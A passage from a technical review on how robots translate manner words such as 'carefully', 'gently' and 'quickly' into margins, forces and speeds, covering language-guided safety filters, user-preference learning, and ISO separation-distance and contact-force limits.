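The arm can approach the boundary but never cross it. At the fastest permitted approach, h takes 1 second to fall from 1 to 0.5 normally and 4 seconds with caution. "Caution" therefore slows the approach to the forbidden region without changing the region's size, giving the robot more time to correct an error.

Operators steered the arm through 40 runs with each type of filter. With a filter that only prevented collisions, an arm carrying water near some books violated the system's limits 65% of the time on average. With the full filter, no run had a violation. The researchers' own system set those limits, so the results show that the filter enforces them, but not whether they are good limits. The filter didn't slow people down in a small bottle-moving study, where they completed 132 tasks an hour with it and 120 without it.

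This filter infers the need for care from the scene, without any instruction. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) let the user add regions to avoid while a wheeled robot is driving, with commands such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". An image model draws a box around whatever the words describe, and the system projects the box onto the floor. It then calculates every position and heading from which the robot could no longer avoid the region, and the filter takes over before the robot reaches any of them. The system kept a real robot out of the taped area and lengthened its trip from 17.6 to 26.2 seconds.

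Neither system turns a user's "carefully" into a distance. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) comes closest. It uses GPT-4o to translate each instruction into a form with five entries: the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. For "be extra careful near stairs", GPT-4o fills in both the buffer and the speeds. The robot obeys the rule if it is far enough from the stairs or slow enough, so it can still use a narrow landing. GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight.

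In all these systems, either a language model guesses the margin or an engineer sets it as a constant. The next step could be to calculate it from an accepted chance of failure, ε, which none of them does. A robot that has measured its own position error could respond to "carefully" by dividing ε by 100 and calculating the margin from the result.

### From a sensible number to a careful motion

A language model can choose sensible margins that have no effect on the robot's motion. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) sent simulated robots through kitchens, each time past one of 18 obstacles. Six were people or animals, six were fragile and six were robust, such as a rubbish bin. The route and the obstacle's position stayed the same, so any consistent difference in clearance or speed should come mostly from what the obstacle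 was. They scored each robot from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means the robot was always most cautious around living things and least cautious around robust ones, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

One model, Qwen3.5-9B, was examined in detail. When asked only for clearances and speeds, it gave numbers that scored 0.98. When it had to write a whole navigation program in the style of *VoxPoser*, the numbers in the program scored 0.45 and the resulting motion scored 0.38.

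Part of the problem was geometric. The program set a clearance around each obstacle and a wider zone in which the robot should slow down, but in all 625 scenarios the slow zone was too small to have any effect. For example, if the clearance is 50 centimetres and the robot's radius is 30, the robot's centre stays 80 centimetres from the obstacle and never enters a slow zone with a radius of 70. Having the model choose the clearance first and then fit the slow zone to it raised the motion score to 0.58, and the slow zone was then large enough in 59% of scenarios.

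VLAs did worse, with collisions in 42% to 59% of the runs where they reached the goal. Bae and colleagues also tried adding safety words to the instructions for a version of π0.5 trained on kitchen navigation. The robot reached the goal without a collision in 38.7% of runs with no safety words, 38.2% when the instruction named the obstacle to avoid, and 35.7% when it also included "Be very careful". The rate was 34.7% when the instruction spelled out the behaviour with "slow down and keep distance". These differences are small and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the words helped.

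### Correcting a robot that carries coffee over a laptop

Users often notice what they want protected only when the robot puts it at risk. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, presents FLEX, a system that learns from complaints such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The robot scores each possible path with a weighted sum of features:

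score = θ₁ · φ₁ + θ₂ · φ₂ + …

Each φ is something the robot can measure, such as closeness to the laptop, and each θ is how much it matters. (These θs are weights and not action parameters.) After a correction, GPT-4o edits the list of features in three steps:

- **Add.** If no existing feature explains the complaint, GPT-4o writes code for a new one, such as closeness to the laptop.
- **Generalize.** It works out the likely reason for the complaint and widens the feature to match, for example from the laptop to all electronics.
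- **Mask.** It removes features that no longer matter, such as closeness to a wooden bowl.

The weights come from demonstrations. The researchers argue that a robot can learn from a demonstration how much something matters but has trouble telling what matters, because a path that avoids the laptop could have been meant to avoid the table's edge instead.

On a scale from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best), FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in seven simulated navigation scenarios, while a method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. Twelve people, who had been told which preference to teach, then typed corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX above the add-only method for task performance, understanding what they meant, and avoiding unwanted changes. In a separate check, FLEX learned the right preferences from these corrections combined with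 expert demonstrations on a real arm, but nobody corrected a real arm as it moved.

FLEX learns what to avoid but not how far to stay away. Given "Stay even further away from the laptop", it ignores "even further". The example code in GPT-4o's prompt measures closeness as

φ = Σ max(0, 0.4 − distance)

summed over the steps of the path, with distances in metres. A path that stays 40 centimetres from the laptop gets the same value as one that stays 2 metres away. If GPT-4o copies this margin, no weight can make the robot prefer 60 centimetres to 40. A multiplier on the margin, like the ones BRIDGE applies to speed, would be a simple addition.

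### How caution goes wrong

A robot can look careful even when its rule omits something it should avoid. In one test sequence for FLEX, a phone overlaps with the laptop, so a robot avoiding only the laptop also avoids the phone, and the user sees nothing wrong. Once the laptop is gone, the rule no longer keeps coffee away from the phone, and the user has to complain again before FLEX widens the rule to electronics. FLEX's edits can also be wrong. In 105 trials of each step, adding failed 8.6% of the time, generalizing 5.7% and masking 3.8%.

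Language models also tend to propose too many safety rules. When Brunke and colleagues' system queried the model about one relationship at a time, it found 99% of more than 50 known rules, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were correct. Querying everything at once was worse on both measures (78% and 29%). Favoring extra rules over missed ones makes sense because a missed rule is usually more dangerous, but each unnecessary rule takes away space that the robot could have used.

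Vague wording can have the same effect. When Santos and colleagues told a robot to avoid the "floormat and weights" in a home gym, it marked off 0.83 times the true area. When they called the same corner an "exercise station", it marked off a region four times too large, covering most of the room.

Wide margins can leave no path. A robot 50 centimetres wide has 35 centimetres on each side in a 1.2-metre corridor, so it can't pass if it must stay 50 centimetres from both walls. Feng and colleagues saw this happen in simulation. With two vague instructions, "be extra careful near stairs" and "fruits can fall from the trees", the robot obeyed the rule in all ten runs but reached the goal in six. In two of the failures, the forbidden region was too large. In the other two, a route existed, but the filter kept overriding the planner. A robot in this position should report that it is stuck and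 ask whether it may pass closer, because a user who sees it standing still can't tell whether it stopped out of caution or because of a fault.

Moving slowly can also be unsafe. Suppose a robot carries a hot pan along 3 metres of kitchen where a child is playing. The trip takes 5 seconds at 0.6 metres per second and 10 seconds at 0.3. If the child is equally likely to run into the robot's path at any moment, halving the speed quarters the energy of a collision but doubles the time in which one can happen. Waiting until the child has left, or taking another route, may be more careful than making the trip at either speed.

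Bae and colleagues found a milder version of this. When they changed only the kitchen's decor, 24 runs that had gone well with the improved program failed, all of them near children or pets. The average slow zone in these runs grew from 106 to 130 centimetres, and in 15 of them the robot ran out of time without touching anything.

Sometimes the careful response is to speed up. Santos and colleagues tested late warnings, given when the robot was already close to the exercise mat. Their system needed 3 seconds to update its filter, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 3 metres in that time. After the latest warning, the robot couldn't avoid the mat, so the best the filter could do was get it off the mat as fast as possible.

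## When users mean different things by the same word

Two people can say "gently" to the same robot about the same task and want different amounts of force. People given the same instruction press, touch and walk differently, so a single setting will disappoint some users. How the robot should respond depends on why their meanings differ.

### Why people disagree

Some people like a stronger push than others. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) showed this in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, using a motorised brace that assists the ankle. While walking on a treadmill, 24 people adjusted the strength and timing of the assistance by feel, without knowing which settings they were changing. Their preferred strength ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres. Repeated searches by the same person had a standard deviation of 1.7 newton-metres, while a range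 that wide among 24 people suggests a standard deviation of about 3 between people. Most of the spread therefore seems to come from differences in taste rather than trouble finding the right setting.

Some physical differences between users also affect the settings they prefer. Handedness mattered in *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), in which 30 people tuned how a robot passed them objects. Twenty-two kept the handover in the middle, and the other eight moved it towards their dominant hand. But height and weight had no effect on preferred exoskeleton settings, according to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022).

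One person's preference can also change. Beginners with the ankle brace wanted more torque as the experiment went on, and people who already knew the technology wanted more than beginners did. A robot that kept using a beginner's first choice would soon provide too little torque.

People may also judge robots and people by different standards. Sucker, Neubauer and Henrich (2024), in *Robot Tasks with Fuzzy Time Requirements from Natural Language Instructions*, tested this by telling half their participants that a robot would carry out their instructions and the other half that a person would. For 12 of 14 instructions, participants accepted a wider range of starting times from the robot. But when they rated a three-minute delay, the most common rating was the lowest possible for the robot and a middling one for the person, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

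### Drawing how satisfied you would be

The main aim of that study was to measure what people accept. The 32 participants, mostly students and staff at the University of Bayreuth, read instructions such as "The assignment should start in 10 minutes!" For each one, they drew a curve showing how satisfied they would be, from 0 to 1, if the work started at each moment in the next hour. These curves are much like the membership curves that engineers draw in fuzzy logic, except that users draw them.

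Sucker and colleagues combined the curves by taking the median satisfaction at each moment, because a few extreme answers can distort a mean. They then looked for a simple shape that fitted the result. For "in" instructions, a trapezoid fitted better than a bell curve, with errors of 0.08 to 0.21 against 0.22 to 0.89. A trapezoid needs just four numbers, a, b, c and d:

- Satisfaction is 0 before a and after d.
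- It rises in a straight line from a to b.
- It stays at its maximum from b to c.
- It falls in a straight line from c to d.

People also gave more leeway to later times. The combined curve for "in 30 minutes" had about eight times the variance of the one for "now", which makes it almost three times as wide. For "after" instructions, satisfaction jumped at the stated time and then slowly declined, so people who say "after 10 minutes" apparently don't want to wait an hour. Individual answers varied a lot here, even though the instruction contained a number.

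All of this concerns "quickly" in the sense of how soon a task starts. The method should carry over to force and speed. A flat top makes sense for force, since nobody can tell 3.0 newtons from 3.1, and people may well allow more leeway for large forces than for small ones. The numbers won't carry over, and neither will the drawing. Most people can imagine waiting ten minutes but not 3 newtons on their forearm, so they would have to feel several forces and rate each. Sucker and colleagues decided against letting people experience sample times in this way because it takes too many trials. They also deliberately kept the task abstract, and they expect the application to affect satisfaction considerably.

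### When the average suits nobody

Suppose 60% of a robot's users like a massage at 1 to 2 newtons and hate anything above 2.5, while the other 40% like 4 to 5 newtons and hate anything below 3.5. The average preferred force is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 2.7 newtons, which they all hate.

Combining whole curves avoids that mistake, but taking their median can hide groups of users. At 4.5 newtons, 60% of users have a satisfaction of 0, so the median is 0, and the median curve is the same as the larger group's curve. With three equal groups that don't overlap, the median would be 0 at every force, as if no force suited anyone. In the two-group case, a mean curve would show both groups, as humps 0.6 and 0.4 high.

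Sucker and colleagues suggest dividing users into subgroups when their curves conflict. The robot then needs to find out which group a new user belongs to, and one reply may be enough. If the robot starts at 1.5 newtons and the user says "harder", it should jump to 4.5, because hardly anyone wants a force in between. A fixed multiplier of 2 would give 3 newtons, which is wrong for both groups.

### Choosing a force before the user has said anything

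With a new user, the robot has only an estimate for the population as a whole. For example, preferred forces for "gently" might follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 newtons and a standard deviation of 1 newton. The mean is then the best first choice only if pressing too hard is as bad as pressing too softly, which is usually not true on skin.

Suppose each newton above the preferred force costs 9 units and each newton below it costs 1. Let p be the share of users who want less than the current force. Pressing slightly harder adds 9 units per newton for each of them and saves 1 unit per newton for everyone else. It is therefore worth pressing harder until

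9p = 1 − p, which gives p = 0.1

The best force to try first is the 10th percentile of users' preferred forces, or 3 − 1.28 × 1 ≈ 1.7 newtons. The best percentile depends on how bad too much force is compared with too little.

| Cost per newton, too hard : too soft | Percentile | First force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50th | 3.0 N |
| 3 : 1 | 25th | 2.3 N |
| 9 : 1 | 10th | 1.7 N |
| 99 : 1 | 1st | 0.7 N |

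At 1.7 newtons, the average penalty per user is about 1.8 units, compared with 4.0 at the mean force. But nine out of ten users will find the robot's touch too soft, so it has to be easy for them to say "harder". The rule also works for the two massage groups, because the 10th percentile falls among the people who like a light touch, so the force suits some users.

The robot becomes less cautious as it learns what a particular user wants. If it estimates that the user wants 3 newtons, give or take 0.3, the same rule gives 2.6. For some tasks, the rule gives a higher force. If gripping a glass too weakly and dropping it is nine times as bad, per newton of error, as squeezing it too hard, the best grip is the 90th percentile, 4.3 newtons.

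The rule's weakness is that someone has to choose the 9. Satisfaction curves could help, because the steepness of each side shows how much people mind errors in that direction. In the fitted curves for "after", the early side was on average 19 times as steep as the late side, which would put the best starting time well after the stated one. Errors also don't always get worse in proportion to their size. A bruise appears at some threshold force, which a rule with a fixed penalty per newton ignores.

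### Updating after "softer" or "fine"

Each reply is uncertain evidence of what the user prefers, because people sometimes say "fine" out of politeness or fail to notice an error. The robot accounts for this with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability it gives each possible preference by the chance that a person with that preference would give this reply, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

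For simplicity, suppose the preferred force is 2, 3 or 4 newtons, with starting probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and that people reply as follows.

| The robot's force is | "Softer" | "Fine" | "Harder" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N too hard | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Right | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| 1 N too soft | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| 2 N too soft | 1% | 4% | 95% |

Under the 9-to-1 rule, the robot starts at 2 newtons, the lowest force that covers at least 10% of its belief. When the user says "harder", the product for a preference of 2 newtons is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. For 3 newtons it is 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35, and for 4 newtons it is 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375. Dividing each product by their total, 0.625, gives the new beliefs. The belief in 2 newtons is now 6%, below the 10% threshold, so the robot moves up to 3 newtons.

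| Preferred force | At the start | After "harder" at 2 N | Then "fine" at 3 N | Or "softer" at 3 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 N | 25% | 6% | 3% | 29% |
| 3 N | 50% | 56% | 78% | 58% |
| 4 N | 25% | 38% | 19% | 13% |
| **Next force** | 2 N | 3 N | 3 N | 2 N |

In the last column, the user contradicts themselves. The robot still rates 3 newtons as the most likely preference, but it returns to 2 newtons because the risk of pressing too hard has grown.

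How much one reply should count depends on how much people differ from each other and how consistent each person is. With the ankle brace, the standard deviation of self-chosen settings was roughly 3 newton-metres between people and 1.7 within one person. A standard formula for combining estimates gives a single self-chosen setting a weight of 3² / (3² + 1.7²), or 76%, and the population average the remaining 24%. Because preferences drift, old replies should lose weight over time. A simple way to do this is to mix the robot's current estimate with its starting estimate after a long break.

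*Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (2024) describes a four-legged robot that learned how far, how stiffly and how fast to shake hands, updating its estimates after each choice the user made. The estimates settled on different values for different people, and 19 of 25 said they were happy with the result.

However, users can end up satisfied even if the robot hasn't learned anything useful. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, people walked in a robotic exoskeleton that guided their legs in either a standard or a personalised pattern. They rated later trials as more comfortable and natural than the first, but their ratings showed no difference between the two patterns. They had probably got used to the robot, so a fair test of personalisation needs a comparison robot that doesn't adapt.

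### Learning from "faster" and "farther from the pan"

The Bayesian example tracks one number, but a user watching a robot pick up a spoon may care about both its speed and its distance from a hot pan. A remark about one of them is also some evidence of which matters more to the user. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns from such remarks.

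The method first learns what the words mean in general. Each training example is a pair of motions, A and B, with a phrase that describes how B differs, such as "move faster". One network turns each motion into a list of numbers φ, and a language model turns the phrase into a list ψ. Training adjusts both until ψ points in the direction of φ_B − φ_A. When a user then watches a motion and says "faster", adding ψ to that motion's φ gives a list that represents an imagined motion that is faster but otherwise similar.

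The second stage learns what this user wants. The system gives each motion a score r and treats the remark as a choice of the imagined motion over the real one:

P(user prefers the imagined motion) = e^r(φ + ψ) / (e^r(φ + ψ) + e^r(φ))

If the imagined motion scores 1 point higher, the probability is 73%. Training raises this probability for the remarks the user made. It also assumes that the user mentioned the most valuable improvement, so "faster" counts as evidence that speed matters more to them than the pan does.

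The system can learn the meaning of "faster" once from shared data, because everyone uses the word to ask for more speed. People differ in how fast is fast enough, but the system can infer each user's preferred speed from which motions they want faster and which they want slower.

Ten people tried the system on a real arm and compared it with one that showed two motions and asked which was better. On average, they scored the language version 23.9% higher and spent 11.3% less time on each question, even though they had to type. Nine found the language version time-efficient, compared with one for the other version, but more people found it convenient to pick from a pair (eight) than to type (six). The robot could choose only among 32 recorded motions. Yang and colleagues suspect that some users in a related test never got what they wanted because no recording matched it.

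### Spoken requests to a car

Some of the few real-world tests of learning from spoken requests about how to move have used cars. *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of a system called Talk2Drive in a Lexus on closed tracks. GPT-4 received the transcribed request along with the weather, the traffic and the speed limit, and wrote a short program that set the car's target speed and how it followed its path. After each trip, the user could comment, for example "a little bit too fast". The system stored the request, the program and the comment in that user's profile, and added them to the prompt next time.

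The measure was the takeover rate, the share of trips in which the human driver took control because they were dissatisfied. On the highway track, for direct requests such as "Drive as fast as you can", the rate was 0.07 with Talk2Drive and 0.33 with a system that reacted to keywords. For mild hints such as "I feel a bit motion-sick right now", it was 0.31 with Talk2Drive and 0.77 with the keyword system. These results mostly show that GPT-4 interprets hints better than a keyword list does, and they provide little evidence about differences between people.

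The test of the stored profiles is more relevant, but it involved only three drivers in a car park. With the memory, their takeover rates fell from 0.14 to 0.07, from 0.23 to 0.08 and from 0.29 to 0.18. *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory, repeated the comparison with a smaller model that runs inside the car. The average rate for three people was 6.67% with the memory and 24.44% without it, which would fit 3 and 11 takeovers in 45 trips. It is encouraging that takeovers were less frequent with the memory for each driver in the first test and on average in the second. But the memory also gives the model more worked examples, which might help even if they came from someone else. Swapping the drivers' profiles would show whether they do.

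When a user's comments conflict, Talk2Drive gives priority to the latest one. This keeps up with changing tastes, but one odd remark can outweigh ten consistent ones, which Bayesian updating would prevent. The speech recogniser may also transcribe the remark wrongly. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) ran Talk2Drive with four language models and the memory switched off. The speech recogniser turned one English request into Welsh and another into the single word "you". With the memory on, errors like these could end up in a user's profile.

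Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, separate a driver's habits from their current request. They recorded 30 people driving in a simulator and trained a vision-language-action model to link each person's questionnaire answers with their driving style. An instruction such as "I'm in a rush" then shifts the car's behaviour from that person's usual style. The table gives average speeds in emergency-braking scenarios for four drivers' profiles.

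| Profile | No style instruction | Aggressive instruction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 8.06 m/s | 9.58 m/s | 1.19 |
| Driver 2 | 4.61 m/s | 4.97 m/s | 1.08 |
| Driver 3 | 5.39 m/s | 6.34 m/s | 1.18 |
| Driver 4 | 7.76 m/s | 8.35 m/s | 1.08 |

Driver 2's car is much slower in a rush than Driver 1's car is on an ordinary day, so a single fixed speed for "in a rush" would be wrong for at least one of them. Multiplying each driver's ordinary speed by about 1.1 would come close for all four. The ratios come from the trained model, so they don't show how much faster these people would want to go.

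Ten evaluators compared each driver's own recordings with the model's driving and rated their similarity at 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10, against 3.5 to 6.2 for an earlier method. The model did nearly as well for two drivers it hadn't trained on as for two it had. But similarity may be the wrong goal, since a person who brakes late may still want a car that brakes early.

### When to ask

A robot could avoid much of this guesswork by asking users what they mean, but that takes time. People took 105 seconds on average to tune two settings on the ankle brace. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that 11 people took 10.9 minutes to tune four settings on a hip exoskeleton. Tuning the handover robot took about 40 handovers per person. Few users would go through that for every manner word and every task.

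A clarifying question is worth asking if the errors it prevents would bother the user more than the question does. A robot therefore has more reason to ask before an action it can't undo or a task it will repeat every day. It shouldn't ask when every likely answer leads to the same action. BRIDGE uses clarifying questions to establish which action parameter a complaint is about, but a robot can also be unsure how much to change that parameter.

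*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis on learning from comparisons, proposes asking the question whose answer should provide the most information. An answer the robot can already predict provides little. In the example with a mean of 3 newtons, a press at 3 newtons provides 1 bit, because half of users will say "softer" and half will say "harder". A press at 1.7 newtons provides only about 0.5 bits, because nine users in ten will say "harder". The lighter press is safer, though, so on skin the robot should probably start there and increase the force in small steps.

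Users can easily answer "Like this, or firmer?" during a light press, but almost none can usefully answer "How many newtons would you like?" It also helps to change one setting at a time. The hip exoskeleton's users did this in 97.5% of their adjustments, although they could have changed several at once.

### When the speaker isn't the person being touched

When a carer tells a robot to scrub a patient's back "a bit harder", it is the patient who feels the force. A system that stores a profile for each speaker, as Talk2Drive does, would look up what the carer means by "harder" and might never consult the patient's preferences.

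*PrioriTouch* (2025) surveyed 98 people aged 32 to 77 on how comfortable they would be with a robot touching each of 37 body regions. The ratings gave the robot a comfort threshold for each region and a ranking of the regions, which it uses when it can't respect every threshold at once. The robot then adjusts the ranking based on feedback. Eight people without visible mobility limitations tried the system in a bed-bathing task. The ratings are a reasonable first guess for a patient who hasn't said anything, but they don't determine what the robot should do when a carer disagrees.

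A simple rule would be to let either person lower the force but require both to agree before the robot raises it:

F = the smaller of F_speaker and F_touched

The robot uses the lower of the carer's and the patient's values, so if the carer's "harder" means 6 newtons and the patient accepts 4, it uses 4. This rule also protects a patient who asks for more pressure than their fragile skin can take, because the carer's "gently" then sets the lower value. If the patient can't answer, F_touched, the force the patient accepts, can come from a low percentile of the population estimate.

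The rule fails when too little force does serious harm. Chest compressions have to be deep even when they are uncomfortable, and a nurse may need to clean a child's wound while the child objects. In these cases a responsible person should be able to override the comfort threshold, and the robot should record who did so. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a patient with reduced sensation may not notice that the robot is pressing too hard.

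A shared car poses a different problem, because everyone in it gets the same ride. If the driver is late and a passenger feels sick, the smaller-value rule lets the passenger set the speed, and a very nervous passenger could make the whole family miss a train. The car could drive smoothly for the passenger and take a faster route for the driver, since sickness probably depends more on braking and cornering than on steady speed. If that isn't enough, the people in the car will have to settle it between themselves.

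## Force and speed limits that no word may override

A robot can match exactly what a user means by "quickly" and still injure someone by obeying. One solution is to let the word choose a value only within a permitted range, and to have a separate layer of software enforce that range. For speed, the layer applies

v = min(v_max, max(v_min, v_word))

where v_word is the speed that the manner word produces, and v_min and v_max are the floor and the ceiling. The layer receives measurements, such as the distance to the nearest person, but not the instruction. A misheard word or a badly trained VLA can then make the robot annoying, but can't push it past the ceiling.

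Some safety layers scale the robot's speed instead of capping it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a robot that runs at its nominal speed when nobody is near, slows steadily as a person approaches, and stops when they enter an inner zone. If "quickly" doubled the nominal speed, the robot would move twice as fast close to a person. The engineer would therefore have to calculate the zones for the fastest speed any word can produce.

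### Which standards apply

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 is mainly for robot manufacturers (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026). Part 2 covers the complete installation, including tools, task and workplace. In the current edition of Part 2, ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" and calls only a whole application collaborative. This makes sense because the same arm can be harmless with a soft gripper and dangerous with a knife.

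The limits on contact with people come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification (ISO, 2016). Most of its requirements are now in Part 2 of ISO 10218. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, note that the contact limits moved across unchanged. The annex on separation distance is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply it, but the annex with the contact limits is informative and offers guidance.

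| Document | Covers | Latest status found, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installations | Current edition from 2025 |
| ISO/TS 15066 | People working alongside industrial robots | 2016 edition still published, due for revision |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, widened to service robots in the new edition | 2014 edition current, replacement in final approval |
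| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that have to balance, such as walking humanoids | Unpublished |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |

ISO standards are voluntary, but manufacturers use them to show that a machine meets the law. In the European Union, the new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that the new ISO 13482 and the standard for balancing robots were still unpublished, so the law may take effect before the standards that would help manufacturers comply are published. The United States has adopted the 2025 text of ISO 10218 as a national standard (van der Hoeven, *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, 2025).

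ISO 10218 is for workplaces where the public has no free access and the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes household products, healthcare robots and service robots that the public can use, so a robot that carries soup around a home comes under ISO 13482. The new edition excludes medical applications, so a robot that washes hospital patients would presumably have to meet medical-device rules instead. Which standard applies depends on how the robot is used, so the same humanoid can fall under different standards in a factory and in a home.

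### How far "quickly" can go near a person

One way to protect people is to make sure that the robot can stop before anyone reaches it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives the required separation distance as

S = v_h · (T_r + T_s) + v_r · T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The terms are:

- **v_h**, the person's speed towards the robot, and **v_r**, the robot's speed towards the person.
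- **T_r**, the time the system takes to react, and **T_s**, the time the robot then takes to stop.
- **S_s**, the distance the robot covers while braking.
- **C**, how far a hand or body can intrude before the sensor detects it.
- **Z_d** and **Z_r**, the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and another 0.5 seconds to stop, braking at 2 metres per second squared. The person covers 1.12 metres in that time, while the robot covers 0.20 metres before braking and 0.25 metres during it. The remaining terms in the calculation add 0.33 metres, so the robot needs 1.90 metres of separation. If the robot were moving at 2 metres per second, it would need 3.65 metres.

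An engineer can also rearrange the formula to find the highest speed allowed at a given distance. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) used an arm with a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and a braking deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, and assumed a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a minimum distance of 25 centimetres. Suppose such an arm normally moves at 0.5 metres per second and "quickly" doubles that.

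| Distance to the person | Highest speed allowed | Ordinary speed | "Quickly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.41 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 0.56 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.31 m/s | 0.31 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
| 0.49 m or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Quickly" has its full effect only when the person is at least 1.5 metres away. At 1 metre it adds 0.06 metres per second, and below about 94 centimetres it adds nothing. To keep the words distinct, the engineer could set each speed as a fraction of the ceiling, such as 50% for ordinary motion and 90% for "quickly". At 1 metre the robot would then move at 0.28 metres per second ordinarily and 0.51 when told "quickly", but its ordinary motion would be slower than it needs to be.

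The speed limit can also largely determine how the robot behaves. In simulations with recorded human movements, the conventional rule slowed Parma and colleagues' arm to 15% of its planned speed on average, and the arm completed 41 laps of its task. With a version that used the person's measured acceleration to predict how close they would come, the arm completed 994 laps but strayed further from its path. Better sensing would probably do more to speed up a robot told to move "quickly" than any change to how it interprets the word.

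The calculation's accuracy depends on how well the robot's braking was estimated. Heavy loads, worn parts and dirty sensors can increase the required distance. The calculation is harder for walking humanoids, because they can't always stop immediately without falling over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that their stopping time depends on balance and the phase of the step, so engineers have to measure the worst case.

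### When the robot may touch someone

A robot that bathes or feeds people can't keep its distance. The alternative is to limit its speed so that a collision stays below a force limit. The standard model treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The highest relative speed is

v_max = F_max / √(μ · k), with 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

Here F_max is the force limit for the body part and k is that part's stiffness. m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, meaning how much of each one's mass resists the collision. The formula comes from setting the collision energy, ½μv², equal to the energy in the compressed tissue at the force limit, F²/2k.

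*Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculates the highest safe speed for an arm that hits a person's chest. The arm's effective mass is 12 kilograms and the person's is 40, so the reduced mass μ is 9.2 kilograms. With a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 240 newtons, the highest speed is 0.50 metres per second. An arm that can't hit anything more sensitive than a chest could therefore slow to that speed near a person instead of stopping.

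Zanella and colleagues calculated average speed limits for a much lighter arm, the Franka Panda. The second column applies if the body part can move away, and the third applies if something behind the body part holds it in place.

| Body part | Free to move | Pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| Chest | 1.55 m/s | 0.76 m/s |
| Lower arm or wrist | 1.69 m/s | 0.62 m/s |
| Hand or fingers | 2.21 m/s | 0.57 m/s |

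A robot that can't detect which part of the body it might hit has to follow the speed limit for the face. With the simpler estimate of the robot's mass from ISO/TS 15066, that limit is 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if the person could be pinned. This leaves little room for "quickly" to increase the speed. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) measured collisions and found that one arm could safely move at 0.45 metres per second with a soft skin that triggered an emergency stop on contact, where the formula allowed 0.13.

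The limits apply to relative speed, so a person who walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 metres per second exceeds the limits for the face and chest, whatever the robot's settings.

### Shields that limit energy

A learned policy can also cause harm by changing how the arm responds during contact. Suppose the arm has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and something holds it 10 centimetres from its target. Its virtual spring stores ½ · 200 · 0.1² = 1 joule. If the policy suddenly raises the stiffness to 2,000, the spring stores 10 joules, and the arm can release the extra energy as a shove.

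Cao, Li and You (2026), in *PaCo-VLA*, put a shield between a VLA and the arm to control such jumps. The VLA proposes a target and the stiffness, damping and virtual mass for admittance control. The shield then checks the proposal 250 times a second:

1. It clips each value to a fixed range, for example 0 to 2,000 newtons per metre for stiffness.
2. It raises the damping if the virtual mass is increasing quickly, or slows the increase if there isn't enough damping available.
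3. It charges any increase in stiffness or virtual mass to an energy budget, called a tank, and scales the change down if the tank can't cover it.
4. It monitors the measured force, slowing the arm to 40% of its speed at a sideways force of 15 newtons and stopping it at 25.

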